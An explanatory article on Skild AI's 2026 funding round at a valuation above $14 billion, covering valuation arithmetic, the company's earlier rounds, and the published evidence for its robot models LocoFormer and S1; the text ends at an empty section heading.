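# Skild AI's $14 billion valuation and the 2025–2026 funding boom for robot foundation models

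## What is Skild AI, and what does a $14 billion valuation mean?

On 14 January 2026, Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company that makes software for controlling robots, announced that it had raised about $1.4 billion at a valuation of more than $14 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026), that was more than triple its valuation seven months earlier. SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, led the investment, and Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's private investment firm took part.

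### The company

Two robotics researchers, Deepak Pathak and Abhinav Gupta, founded Skild AI in 2023. Pathak is the chief executive and Gupta the president. Both had been professors at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and had worked at Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, traces the idea for Skild AI to conversations they had there.

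Their academic work bears directly on what the company sells. Gupta joined Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute in 2009 and worked on how robots grasp objects, walk and navigate. Pathak, who took a doctorate at Berkeley, published a much-cited 2017 paper on "artificial curiosity", a method that makes a learning program seek out situations it cannot yet predict. In 2021 and 2022 the pair developed a method for training robot controllers in simulation and then running them on real machines, and won an award for it at a leading robot-learning conference. They left their teaching posts to start the company, which worked out of public view until it published *Announcing our $300M Series A Funding* in July 2024.

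Skild AI's product, the Skild Brain, is a program that runs on robots designed and built by other firms. The company has announced work with two makers of industrial robots, ABB Robotics and Universal Robots. Outside developers can also build on the Skild Brain through a programming interface, which lets them give a robot a task and leave the details of movement to the model. By contrast, Figure, a California company, builds both the AI and the humanoid (a robot of roughly human form) that the AI controls.

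Skild AI is a software company, but it also offers complete robot systems for visual inspection, data collection and patrols, according to Preqin's *Skild AI, Inc*, an entry in a database of private investments. Other companies make the hardware for these systems, so some of Skild AI's revenue may include the price of equipment it has to buy. A dollar of that revenue leaves less profit than a dollar from licensing software.

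### One model for many robots

The usual way to automate a job is to program one machine to do it. An engineer who sets up a robot arm on a car assembly line specifies where the arm should move, how fast, and when the gripper should close. The arm then repeats the sequence very accurately. If the factory moves the parts bin, changes the part or buys an arm from another maker, the engineer has to redo at least some of the work.

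Machine learning relaxes this somewhat. A learned controller takes in camera images and joint readings and outputs motor commands. It learns the mapping from examples, so no engineer has to write the movements down. But the examples usually come from one particular body, or *embodiment*. A model for robotic arms needs footage of robotic arms, as SiliconANGLE's *Robot software startup Skild AI raises $1.4B round* (2026) points out, and little of that is publicly available. The more specialised the robot, the less there is. So a team that has taught one machine to do something may have to start collecting data again for the next.

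A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on varied data from robots, videos and simulations, then use as a starting point for many tasks and machines instead of starting over for each one. The idea comes from language AI, where developers train one network on a huge amount of text and then use it for translation, programming and much else. Companies call the wider field *physical AI*, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, mainly in robots and vehicles.

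Foundation models are harder to build for robots than for text because robots have different bodies. Text looks much the same to every language model, but an arm with seven joints needs seven motor commands at each instant, while a four-legged robot commonly needs twelve, and a wrong command has quite different consequences for each. Skild AI's answer is a model it calls "omni-bodied". Its *Announcing Series C* (2026) describes a single model, trained at first mainly on simulations and videos of people, that can control four-legged robots, humanoids, tabletop arms and arms on moving bases without knowing in advance which body it has. The company contrasts this with "bespoke solutions" that engineers build from scratch for particular robots and tasks.

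Skild AI's own language does not always make clear how much of that it has achieved and how much it intends. The company wrote in the blog post that the Skild Brain "will operate" any machine that can move, but in a press release issued the same day it wrote that the model "will eventually be able to operate it". The press release's wording is the safer reading. The company also plans on *post-training*, or training the general model further on examples of particular tasks. Some of those examples come from robots already working for customers, and others come from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records what the robot sensed and did. A foundation model can therefore reduce the training needed for a new job without eliminating it.

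A firm that programs robots one job at a time has to pay engineers for every new contract, so its costs grow roughly with its sales. A firm with a model that really transferred between machines could spend heavily on training once, then spread the cost over every robot that ran the model. Each robot in service would also send back data for improving the model. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, has the same goal of controlling any robot, so Skild AI's description of its model as the industry's first deserves some caution.

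### How a private company gets a price

Skild AI is private, so its valuation is set only when it sells shares, whereas a company listed on a stock exchange has a new share price every few seconds. Each sale is called a *funding round*, and the larger ones are named in order: Series A, Series B, Series C. Skild AI's January 2026 sale was its Series C.

In a round the company creates new shares, and investors negotiate a price for them. Multiplying that price by all the company's shares, old and new, gives the valuation. The count is normally "fully diluted", which means that it includes shares that do not exist yet but that employees and others have rights to acquire. Warren (2024), in *Pre-money vs. post-money valuations*, sets out the arithmetic for Carta, a company whose software keeps track of who owns shares in start-ups. The *pre-money valuation* is the agreed value before the new cash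 arrives, and the *post-money valuation* is the value afterwards:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new cash

investors' stake = new cash ÷ post-money valuation

price per share = pre-money valuation ÷ fully diluted shares before the round

The investors' stake is their investment divided by the post-money valuation, because their cash now belongs to the company, which they own together with the other shareholders.

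For Skild AI the result depends on which kind of valuation the $14 billion is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the company had 1.26 billion fully diluted shares before the round. (The real number makes no difference to the percentages.)

| | If $14 billion is post-money | If $14 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new cash | $12.6 billion | $14 billion |
| Price per share | $10.00 | $11.11 |
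| New shares sold for $1.4 billion | 140 million | 126 million |
| Value after the new cash | $14 billion | $15.4 billion |
| New shares as part of the whole | 10% | 9.1% |

The earlier shareholders own the rest. If $14 billion is the post-money valuation, a founder who owned 20% of the company before the round would own 18% after it. Investors call this *dilution*. The founder is not necessarily worse off, because each share is now priced higher than in the previous round.

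### Before or after the new money?

Neither of Skild AI's announcements specifies whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. The blog post says the new investment "catapults our valuation to over $14 billion", and the press release says the funding "brings the company's valuation to over $14 billion". Bloomberg, drawing on an interview with Pathak, also reported a valuation of more than $14 billion without specifying which kind. "Brings the company's valuation to" sounds like a post-money figure, which would include the new cash, but people use such phrases loosely.

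Preqin lists the valuation as $14 billion post-money. This label comes from one database entry rather than from the company or its investors, and Preqin gives a flat $14 billion, while Skild AI says "over" $14 billion. Still, post-money is also the natural reading of the company's wording, so it is the better working assumption. It is also the more cautious one, because a $14 billion pre-money valuation would make Skild AI worth about $15.4 billion after the round.

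On that assumption, the new shares represent at most about 10% of the company. The press release gives the cash as "close to" $1.4 billion and the valuation as "over" $14 billion, and both qualifiers lower the percentage. At a post-money valuation of $14.5 billion, it would be 9.7%. More than twenty investors split those shares, and Skild AI's announcements don't say how much each paid.

Skild AI's previous round shows how easily the two measures can be confused. Mascarenhas and Drew, in *Skild AI Round Gets Pricier as Robot Fever Rises*, reported that the company was close to raising $500 million at $4.2 billion, "not including the investment". Months later, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia and SoftBank to invest $1B in robotic brains startup* (2025) put the valuation at $4.7 billion after the $500 million investment. The two figures fit a single deal, although they could be mistaken for a disagreement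 or a rise in price between the reports.

### What the number measures

Investors paid about $1.4 billion in the round. The rest of the $14 billion comes from applying the price of the new shares to all the existing ones. Nobody offered $14 billion for the whole company, and the round does not show that anyone would have. According to Warren, both kinds of valuation express how much investors will pay for a certain percentage of a company, reflecting their view of its growth prospects, and neither is an exact appraisal of its assets and liabilities.

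The terms of a sale can also change the price per share without changing the announced valuation. Investors often ask a start-up to set aside more shares for future employees before they invest. Those shares usually count as pre-money shares, so the same pre-money valuation is divided among more shares and each new share costs less.

Investors in a funding round usually buy *preferred shares*, which carry rights that ordinary (or common) shares lack. For example, if somebody buys the company, common shareholders usually get money only after lenders and preferred shareholders have received theirs in full, according to a glossary from the US securities regulator (SEC, 2024). Founders and employees mostly hold common shares. The headline valuation still prices every share as though it were one of the newest preferred shares, which is one way it can overstate what a company is worth.

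Some of the buyers in January were *strategic investors*, companies that invest partly because they are, or hope to become, suppliers, customers or partners. Skild AI lists LG, Schneider Electric, Salesforce's venture arm and the hospital group CommonSpirit as strategic investors, and its press release adds Samsung. An electronics manufacturer that might one day run Skild AI's software in its factories has reasons to invest that a pension fund lacks, so it may accept a higher price.

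### Measuring the price against sales

To compare companies of different sizes, investors often use a *revenue multiple*, the valuation divided by annual revenue. A young company may not have a full year of sales, so it may instead report *run-rate revenue*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. If a company takes in $1 million in a month, its run-rate is $12 million, even if it earned nothing in the eleven months before. The measure is reasonable for a business with steady subscriptions, but it is misleading when the month was unusually good or included a single large delivery.

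Skild AI's first reported revenue figure can be read in two ways. The company wrote in January that revenue had gone from zero to about $30 million "in just a few months in 2025". Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, took this to mean roughly $30 million of revenue in less than six months. SiliconANGLE described it as $30 million of *annualized* revenue, a run-rate of $2.5 million a month. At that rate, the company would take in $15 million in six months, half of Tutova's figure.

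By September 2026 the company itself was using the term "run-rate revenue". Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*, reported the new figure ten months after the product's launch. If Skild AI calculated it from a single month, that month brought in about $8.3 million. The $14 billion valuation is about 467 times the earlier $30 million revenue figure and 140 times the new one. Investors who agreed the price in January were paying the higher multiple. The lower multiple compares that price with sales from the following autumn, so it shows how much revenue had grown relative to the valuation by then.

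## How did the valuation rise from $1.5 billion to more than $14 billion?

Investors valued Skild AI at $1.5 billion in July 2024, about $4.7 billion in mid-2025 and more than $14 billion in January 2026. The company first sold shares to outside investors in 2023, in a much smaller *seed round*. The valuation in that round is not public.

| Round | Date | New cash | Value before the cash | Value after the cash | Lead investors |
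|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2023 | $14.5 million | not public | not public | Lightspeed, Sequoia |
| Series A | July 2024 | $300 million | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | Lightspeed, Coatue, SoftBank, Bezos Expeditions |
| Series B | May or June 2025 | $500 million | $4.2 billion | $4.7 billion | SoftBank |
| Series C | January 2026 | $1.4 billion | $12.6 billion | $14 billion | SoftBank |

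The Series A and Series C rows assume that the announced valuations include the new cash, which Skild AI has not confirmed. The Series B row relies on conflicting figures from reporters and databases.

### Series A: $1.5 billion before a public model

The seed round raised $14.5 million, according to *Skild AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. The venture capital firms Lightspeed Venture Partners and Sequoia Capital co-led the round. The brokerage Public's web page *Skild AI* (2026) lists the amount as $14 million and the date as 10 August 2023.

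Less than a year later, the company was selling shares at a valuation of $1.5 billion. While the deal was still being negotiated, Palazzolo and Efrati of The Information reported in *Venture FOMO Hits Robotics* that the round was for nearly $300 million, with Lightspeed and Coatue Management among the buyers. They wrote that investors were paying "a hefty premium" for robotics start-ups that used AI, hoping that one would become the OpenAI of robotics. The final terms were almost the same. Skild AI announced the round on 9 July 2024, and Latham & Watkins (2024), its law firm in the deal, reported the next day that the sale had closed.

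Skild AI had shown the public very little by then. Its Series A announcement claimed "unparalleled generalization" across different robots and tasks, including handling objects, walking and navigation. The announcement gave no measurements, named no customers, and described the model's uses mostly in the future tense. *SoftBank, Nvidia looking to invest in Skild AI at $14 billion valuation* (Reuters, December 2025) reports that the company did not unveil its first general-purpose model until July 2025. Investors may well have seen private demonstrations, but outsiders could judge the $1.5 billion valuation only by the founders' research record and the company's description of its plans.

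If $1.5 billion was the post-money valuation, the Series A investors received 20% of the company for their $300 million.

### Series B: several reported prices for one round

The next price took months to settle. Bloomberg's *SoftBank in Talks to Lead $500 Million AI Robotics Funding* (2025) reported that in late January 2025 SoftBank was negotiating to lead a $500 million investment at a $4 billion valuation. Mascarenhas and Drew's article in The Information about the round getting "pricier" then reported a valuation of $4.2 billion before the new money. That was an increase of 5% if the earlier $4 billion excluded the new investment, or 20%, from $3.5 billion, if it included it.

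On 12 June, Bloomberg's *Nvidia, Samsung Plan Investments in Robotics Startup Skild AI* (2025) put the valuation at around $4.5 billion. PitchBook, a database of private investments, listed it at $4.7 billion, the figure Reuters used in December.

The post-money valuation was probably $4.7 billion, which equals the reported pre-money valuation of $4.2 billion plus the $500 million raised. This match is weaker evidence if PitchBook got its figure by adding the two numbers itself, as it may have. Bloomberg's $4.5 billion could be a loose rounding of $4.7 billion, or it could be January's $4 billion valuation plus the $500 million, repeated after the valuation had changed.

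The small gap between $4.5 billion and $4.7 billion helps explain why reporters described the next valuation differently. A valuation of $14 billion is 2.98 times $4.7 billion, which explains Reuters' "nearly triple", and 3.11 times $4.5 billion, which fits the "more than triple" that Bloomberg reported in January 2026. Reuters was also describing a proposed valuation of around $14 billion, while Bloomberg was describing a final one of more than $14 billion. Both descriptions could therefore be right on the $4.7 billion base if the final valuation was above $14.1 billion.

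Reports also differ on the month of the round. SiliconANGLE dated it to May 2025. Public's page gives 12 June, but that is the day Bloomberg published its story, which still described the Nvidia and Samsung investments as plans. Bloomberg's phrase "seven months ago", from mid-January, also points to June. Start-ups often take in a round's money in stages, so SoftBank may have invested in May and the smaller investors some weeks later. Arise TV's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Surges Past $14 Billion Valuation* wrongly places the $4.5 billion valuation in mid-2024, when Skild AI announced a valuation of $1.5 billion.

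The amount the company raised is less certain. According to Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper summarising Bloomberg's reporting, SoftBank was investing $100 million, Nvidia $25 million and Samsung $10 million, while LG, Hanwha and Mirae Asset were each investing $5 million to $10 million. Those sums total $150 million to $165 million. If the round was $500 million, about two-thirds of it came from investors whose individual contributions are not public.

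Some databases show a much smaller Series B than the usual figure of $500 million. Public's page lists only $100 million, and Robotics Press' *Deep Signal* notes that Crunchbase lists $135 million, which is $365 million below the usual figure. Both numbers match reported investments, since SoftBank's contribution was $100 million, and SoftBank, Nvidia and Samsung together contributed $135 million. The databases most likely recorded only the contributions that reporters had named. Bloomberg, The Information and PitchBook all had $500 million, so that remains the better figure, although the first two were describing a deal that had not closed.

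The same problem runs through the published totals for all of Skild AI's fundraising. The four rounds add up to about $2.2 billion:

$14.5 million + $300 million + $500 million + $1,400 million = $2,214.5 million

Arise TV's "roughly $2 billion" is close to that. But Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, gave the total as "nearly $1.7 billion", which is about the sum of Series A and Series C, without Series B. Robotics Press reported "over $1.83 billion", which matches the sum of Series A, Series C and a Series B of $135 million. So these totals differ mainly in how much they include for Series B.

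Skild AI had not yet unveiled its general-purpose model when investors negotiated the Series B price. Some people at Samsung judged Skild's technology somewhat weaker than competitors', according to Asia Business Daily, but Samsung invested anyway, partly to stay close to Skild's technology and staff.

### Series C: the same price, more money

On 8 December 2025, about six months after the Series B, Reuters reported that SoftBank and Nvidia were in talks to invest in the next round, which would raise more than $1 billion at a valuation of around $14 billion. Reuters had seen a *term sheet*, a short document in which investors propose a price and the main conditions. One source said the details could still change and that the parties expected to close before Christmas.

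The valuation barely changed after that, but the round grew. On 14 January, Skild AI announced that it had raised close to $1.4 billion, about $400 million more than SiliconANGLE had expected from the December reports. Public's page splits the round into two entries, one of $1 billion and one of $310 million. That would fit a first sale on roughly the terms Reuters saw, followed by a second to investors who joined later. However, the page dates both entries to the day of the announcement, and they total $1.31 billion, less than the amount Skild AI announced.

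At least one investor bought its shares before the announcement. Destiny Tech100, a publicly traded fund that invests in private companies, must report its holdings to the US securities regulator. Its *Supplement No. 3* (2026) lists Skild AI Series C preferred shares among the fund's holdings on 31 December 2025. They made up 2.3% of a $434 million portfolio, or about $10 million. Investors had therefore settled the price of at least some Series C shares by the end of December, so the two valuations were somewhat less than seven months apart.

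The extra $400 million also makes it more likely that the $14 billion is a post-money valuation, meaning it includes the new cash. Investors who buy the same class of shares in a round normally pay the same price per share, so when more of them join, the post-money valuation rises and the pre-money valuation stays the same. If the December terms were $13 billion plus $1 billion in cash, another $400 million would bring the total to $14.4 billion, and Skild AI could accurately say "over $14 billion". If the company had been worth $14 billion before the cash, it could have announced a valuation of more than $15 billion and would have had an obvious reason to do so. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the final terms are private and SiliconANGLE gave the new valuation as a flat $14 billion.

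The Series C investors had more evidence to examine than earlier investors. SiliconANGLE reported that Skild AI had published videos in July 2025 of robots picking up dishes and climbing stairs, and had announced partnerships with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and LG CNS, an LG subsidiary that provides computing services. Skild AI also had paying customers and said its revenue was about $30 million. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that the company's technology had impressed SoftBank in pilot projects. Outsiders could see only the videos, and Skild AI had chosen what to film.

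### How much of the increase was a higher price?

The valuation rose by $12.5 billion between July 2024 and January 2026, but some of that is simply the cash that investors put in. To separate the two, investors calculate a *step-up*, the pre-money valuation of a round divided by the post-money valuation of the round before:

step-up = new pre-money valuation ÷ previous post-money valuation

A step-up of 1 would mean that the new investors valued the existing company at the same amount as the previous investors had. Skild AI's step-up depends on how one interprets the announced valuations.

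| Rounds | Assumption | Calculation | Step-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A to Series B | $1.5 billion includes the Series A cash | 4.2 ÷ 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Series A to Series B | $1.5 billion excludes it | 4.2 ÷ 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Series B to Series C | $14 billion includes the Series C cash | 12.6 ÷ 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Series B to Series C | $14 billion excludes it | 14 ÷ 4.7 | 3.0 |

If the valuations are read as post-money, the two step-ups are almost equal, but the second took about seven months between announcements, compared with ten or eleven for the first. The uncertain size of the Series B makes little difference. If the round was $135 million, the company was worth about $4.3 billion after it, and the second step-up becomes 2.9.

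New cash from the Series B and Series C accounted for $1.9 billion of the $12.5 billion increase. The other $10.6 billion came from investors valuing the existing company more highly, by $2.7 billion in the Series B and $7.9 billion in the Series C.

For example, an investor who paid $15 million in the Series A would have received 1% of the company. The new shares sold in the next two rounds would have reduced that stake to about 0.8%, which would be worth about $113 million at a valuation of $14 billion. That is 7.5 times the original investment, although the company's valuation rose 9.3 times. The true multiple is probably a little lower, because companies also create shares for employees between rounds, which dilutes other shareholders. The gain is also unrealized until the investor sells the stake.

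Existing shareholders had to buy new shares to maintain their percentages of the company. An investor who owned 5% before the Series C would have needed to buy 5% of the new shares, for about $70 million. *Skild AI Raises $1.4 Billion At $14 Billion Valuation* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that Lightspeed, Felicis, Coatue and Sequoia "increased their stakes" in the round. They bought more shares, but without the amounts we can't tell whether their percentages rose or fell.

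SoftBank had helped lead the Series A, so it already owned part of Skild AI when it led the two later rounds at higher prices. A higher price made SoftBank's new shares more expensive, but it also raised the paper value of the shares it already had. A lead investor with no earlier stake would have been a more independent check on the price.

### Since January 2026

The Series C appears to be Skild AI's latest round. Public's page listed nothing newer at the end of May 2026, and Tutova still used the $14 billion valuation in late August. No reports of a later round, or of talks about one, seem to have appeared by early December. Employees or early investors may have sold shares privately since the Series C, but companies do not have to publicise such sales.

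The January price therefore predates two of the company's more important announcements. In August, Skild AI introduced S1, the model that it says can learn a task from a single video. In September, Popa reported the $100 million revenue run-rate. No funding round has yet set a valuation that reflects this news.

The closest thing to a newer price is an estimate from the *secondary market*, where existing shareholders sell to other investors and the company receives nothing. Public's page put Skild AI's shares at $66 each in April 2026, up 126% in six months, which implies an earlier price of about $29. But the six months include the Series C, so much of the rise may only reflect the price investors agreed to in that round. Converting $66 a share into a valuation of the whole company would also require knowing how many shares exist.

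## What can Skild's robot model do, and how well has it been tested?

When investors valued Skild AI at $14 billion, the most detailed public evidence for its technology was a paper about making robots walk and roll. The company published its main results on handling objects in August 2026, seven months after it announced the valuation. Those results are promising, but Skild AI designed and ran the tests itself, and no outside group appears to have repeated them.

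### How Skild AI trains the model

A company training a language model can start with text from the internet. Nobody has a comparable collection of robots' camera images matched with motor commands, and recording one on real machines is slow and expensive. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025), the post that introduced the Skild Brain, argued that the company needed trillions of examples and that collecting 100 trillion would take years even if everyone on Earth helped.

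In January 2026, Skild AI said it pre-trains the model on simulations and videos of people, then post-trains it on data from teleoperation and from robots already at work.

A simulation calculates how a virtual robot would move and what would happen when it touched something. The model can train there by *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries movements, receives a score for the result and adjusts to score higher. Falls do no damage, and many virtual robots can train at once. Nvidia's *Robotics and Edge AI* describes Skild AI running thousands of them, with different bodies, to gather "a millennium of experience within days". But simulators only approximate friction and contact, so a movement that works on the virtual robot may fail on the real one.

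Videos of people cover a much wider range of tasks and places. But Skild AI's *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) explains that a video doesn't record forces or touch, and that a human hand differs from a robot's gripper. A model that learns from a video of someone lifting a kettle has to infer how a robot could get the same result with a different body. The company wrote that its model could learn new skills from video plus less than an hour of robot data, but it gave no success rates.

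Teleoperation recordings combine camera images with the joint positions and motor commands that the videos lack, so every example already fits the robot's body. But each hour of data takes an hour of somebody's work and ties up a robot. Robots working for customers can supply data from more varied places, although Nvidia notes that the shared model can use this data only where customer agreements permit.

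Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, the August 2026 post about its current flagship model, rates the main sources as follows:

| Source | Closeness to the robot | Diversity | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| People using sensor gloves or handheld grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| First-person videos of people | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

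The low rating for simulation's diversity is a little surprising, because Pathak called simulation very diverse in an interview with Wessling. The two assessments probably differ because a program can vary robots' bodies and the ground they walk on almost endlessly, but someone has to build a virtual kitchen before a robot can cook in it.

The training recipe also changed between January and August. A diagram in Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) shows teleoperation and glove data in S1's pre-training, alongside simulation and human video. The January description included teleoperation only in post-training. S1 may therefore depend more on expensive, hand-collected data than investors would have gathered from that description. Skild AI also wrote that it spends three dollars checking data for every dollar it spends collecting it.

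### What investors could see by January 2026

The public first saw the Skild Brain on 29 July 2025, in videos of robots handling dishes and climbing stairs. According to Skild AI, a slower program in the model decided what to do, such as where to go or what to pick up, and a faster one turned each decision into joint angles and motor torques. Roboticists call such a program a *policy*, a learned rule for choosing the robot's next action.

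A week later the company showed the faster level controlling a humanoid. In Skild AI's *One Model, Any Scenario* (2025), the robot walks through parks and up fire escapes, using camera images and joint readings without building a map first. It carries boxes on stairs, keeps its balance when people push it, and climbs steps only 3 cm deeper than its foot. The company wrote that the robot could climb "endless sets of stairs without stumbling", but didn't report how many attempts the robot made or how often it fell. Without those figures, the video shows only that the robot did these things at least once. Skild AI itself warned in *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) that videos shot in controlled conditions "create an illusion of competence".

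That warning accompanied the company's best evidence of the period. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) tested whether one policy could control robot bodies it had not been trained on. All three authors worked at Skild AI, but the paper appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Robot Learning, a leading venue in the field.

The researchers first wrote a program that generated about 100,000 virtual two-legged and four-legged robots, including wheeled versions of both. The program varied the robots' joints, weight and balance widely, and the researchers did not copy the specifications of any robot on the market. The policy sends commands to one standard list of joints, long enough to cover most robots, and each robot uses the entries that match its own motors. During training, the policy earned points for moving at the requested speed and staying upright, and lost points for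 wasting torque or moving jerkily.

LocoFormer receives no description of the robot's body, so it needs a memory to infer the body from what happens after each command. Earlier walking policies typically used only the last few hundred milliseconds of history. A six-layer version of LocoFormer can use the last 896 steps, about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second. The policy also keeps its memory after a fall, so it can use a failed attempt to improve the next one. In this *in-context learning*, the robot's behaviour changes with recent experience while the model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same.

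The researchers then tested the policy in simulation on ten robots modelled on real ones, including humanoids, four-legged machines and robots on wheels. They tested each robot in 1,000 settings with rough ground and altered physics. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how far the robot travelled towards a randomly chosen goal.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, with no practice | 0.96 |
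| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Short-memory policy that received a description of the body | 0.78 |
| Simpler type of network with LocoFormer's training | 0.37 |
| Specialist policies, each trained on the robot in question | 0.99 |

LocoFormer scored nearly as well as the specialists and much better than the policy that knew the robot's design but had a short memory. Practice helped most on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, where five seconds of it raised the score from 0.87 to 0.96.

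Training the general policy took 500 times as much computing as training one specialist. Liu and colleagues point out that this is very little per robot when divided among 100,000 bodies, but customers don't own 100,000 kinds of walking robot. The general policy saves computing only if it replaces more than 500 specialists, although it could be worthwhile sooner because engineers wouldn't have to tune each specialist.

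The real-world tests used four robot models from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on the other three legs after two or three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it needed seven or eight seconds to find a way of moving. On its hind legs alone, it fell at first, then walked on its third attempt. These are impressive recoveries from damage that the policy never encountered in training. But the paper doesn't report how many trials on real robots succeeded or failed, so the 0.96 applies only to simulation.

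LocoFormer therefore gave investors good reason to think that one policy could move many different robot bodies, but no evidence that one could pick up objects, assemble them or cook. Liu and colleagues expected the method to extend to other skills, especially where simulation could supply the data, but handling objects involves more kinds of contact and many more possible goals than walking to a point. Some investors had more evidence, since SoftBank had seen pilot projects, but the results are private.

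### S1: learning a task from one video

Skild AI announced its S1 model on 25 August 2026 (van Weelie, *Skild AI launches S1*, 2026). S1 applies in-context learning to handling objects. A person records a video of a task and gives it to the model as a prompt, and the robot attempts the task with no further training.

To make this possible, Skild AI pre-trained S1 on examples in which only a video demonstration specified the task. The demonstration might come from a different room, camera angle or body, so S1 could not just copy the movements. It had to learn which objects matched those in the video, what the demonstrator was trying to do and how far the task had progressed.

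The company showed S1 potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. S1 had not been trained on any of these tasks, some of which last up to ten minutes and involve dozens of steps. The company's figure of 11 minutes from demonstration to execution comes from the plant task, for which staff recorded a demonstration from 9:16 to 9:22 one evening and the robot began work at 9:27. Setting up the scene had taken another 22 minutes. Pathak told Wessling that after S1 flipped a pancake, the company searched its millions of hours of training data for any example of flipping and found none.

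Skild AI also ran a controlled comparison between a policy trained to follow a video and one trained to follow a written instruction, as an ordinary *vision-language-action model* (VLA) does. Both used the same training data and amount of computing, and their designs differed only in the part that processes the prompt. The company repeated the comparison with 1,000 to 100,000 hours of data and tested the policies on tasks from the training data ("seen") and on new ones ("unseen").

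| Test | Video prompt | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks, 1,000 hours of training data | 43% | 53% |
| Seen tasks, 100,000 hours | 96% | 89% |
| Unseen tasks, 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

With little data, the written prompt worked better. Skild AI says this is because a video contains far more detail than a sentence, and a model with few examples can rely on the wrong details. With more data, the video prompt did better, slightly on seen tasks and by a factor of seven on unseen ones. A video shows how to do an unfamiliar movement and the order of the steps, which a short instruction may leave out.

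The two policies were otherwise very similar, so the comparison is good evidence that video prompts help this kind of model with new tasks. The size of the benefit is harder to judge because the 9% depends partly on the wording of the instructions, which the post doesn't include. Step-by-step instructions might have worked better than a one-line request. Both policies are Skild AI's, so the comparison can't show that S1 beats a competitor's model.

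In another experiment, Skild changed the conditions of one task the model had already seen. It moved the objects by up to 30 cm, replaced them with similar ones, or arranged them so that the robot had to make half its movements with the other arm. In the arm-switching test, the policy prompted with text lost up to three times as much performance as the one prompted with video. But the video-prompted policy also got markedly worse when the demonstration implied using the wrong arm, so it would help to film demonstrations in a layout close to the one the robot will face.

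Finally, Skild AI tested how much ordinary training a video could replace. It took the policy with the written prompt and trained it further on between 1 and 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations of the new tasks. By interpolating between the results, the company estimated that this policy needed about 380 demonstrations to reach the 66% that the other policy achieved with one video. Nvidia estimated that collecting 380 demonstrations by hand would take 50 to 100 hours.

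The policy retrained on 2,000 demonstrations completed 86% of steps, compared with 66% for the policy that had only a video. Collecting those demonstrations at Nvidia's rate would take roughly 260 to 530 hours. A video is therefore a much quicker way to start a robot on a new job, but a factory that will repeat the job for years may still prefer to pay for the demonstrations.

### What a 66% success rate means

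These percentages are averages per step, so the 66% figure for new tasks is not the share of tasks S1 completed. When a robot failed at a step, a person fixed the problem so that the company could grade the remaining steps. This is a sensible way to get more information from each run, but it removes the effects of earlier mistakes. Without help, a spilled jug or a dropped part could ruin the remaining steps.

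Small differences per step become large ones over a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each with the same chance of success, *p*, whatever happened before, and the robot gets only one try at each. Then:

chance of finishing the job = *p*²⁰

| Success per step | Where Skild AI reported it | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Seen tasks, video prompt | 44% |
| 89% | Seen tasks, written prompt | 10% |
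| 86% | Unseen tasks, after 2,000 demonstrations | 5% |
| 66% | Unseen tasks, video prompt | about 1 in 4,000 |

The last row is certainly too pessimistic for some tasks. The company filmed S1 carrying out unseen tasks with dozens of steps, which would be very unlikely at odds of 1 in 4,000. The row is too low partly because S1 often tries again when it makes a mistake. With three tries at each step and a 66% chance on each try, it would complete 96% of steps and finish the whole job 45% of the time. But if Skild AI counted a step as successful when the robot managed it on the second try, the 66% already includes the benefit of retries, and this correction would be too generous.

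Difficulty also varies between tasks. S1 could average 66% by nearly always finishing some tasks and nearly always failing others. It would then complete far more whole jobs than the formula predicts.

The S1 post doesn't report how often the robot finishes a job without help or how long it takes, which a customer would want to know. It also omits the number of tasks and attempts in each test, so readers can't tell how much chance might contribute to a difference such as 96% versus 89%. Skild AI chose the tasks, graded the results and decided which tasks counted as unseen. None of this suggests that the numbers are wrong, but it makes them weaker evidence than the same numbers from an outside laboratory.

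### One model for every body and task?

Skild AI's pitch to investors is that its model can control any robot and do any task. LocoFormer is evidence for the first ability, on walking and rolling, and S1 is evidence for the second, with robot arms. The public results don't yet show both abilities in one model. Pathak told Wessling in August that the results on humanoids adapting to broken limbs came from an earlier version, and that Skild AI had not yet had time to scale S1 to humanoids. He also said the model was not quite ready for people's homes.

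A month later Skild AI showed a humanoid playing soccer. The policy had learned by *self-play*, competing in simulation against recent versions of itself. Skild AI wrote that it gave the model "a single objective: score", and that dribbling, tackling and shielding the ball emerged over 140 years of simulated play. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the policy first went through drills based on human movements, so it did not learn the game through self-play alone.

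The soccer result matters because a model that learns from people's demonstrations may never do much better than those people, whereas self-play could take it further. DeepMind's Go-playing programs improved this way. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and soccer has goals to count. Someone would have to decide how to score folding laundry or wiring a cabinet before a robot could practise those tasks in the same way. Skild AI wrote that it was extending the method to everyday tasks. It published no match results or success rates for the soccer robot, and didn't explain how much of the robot's skill came from S1.

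### Does pre-training raise the ceiling?

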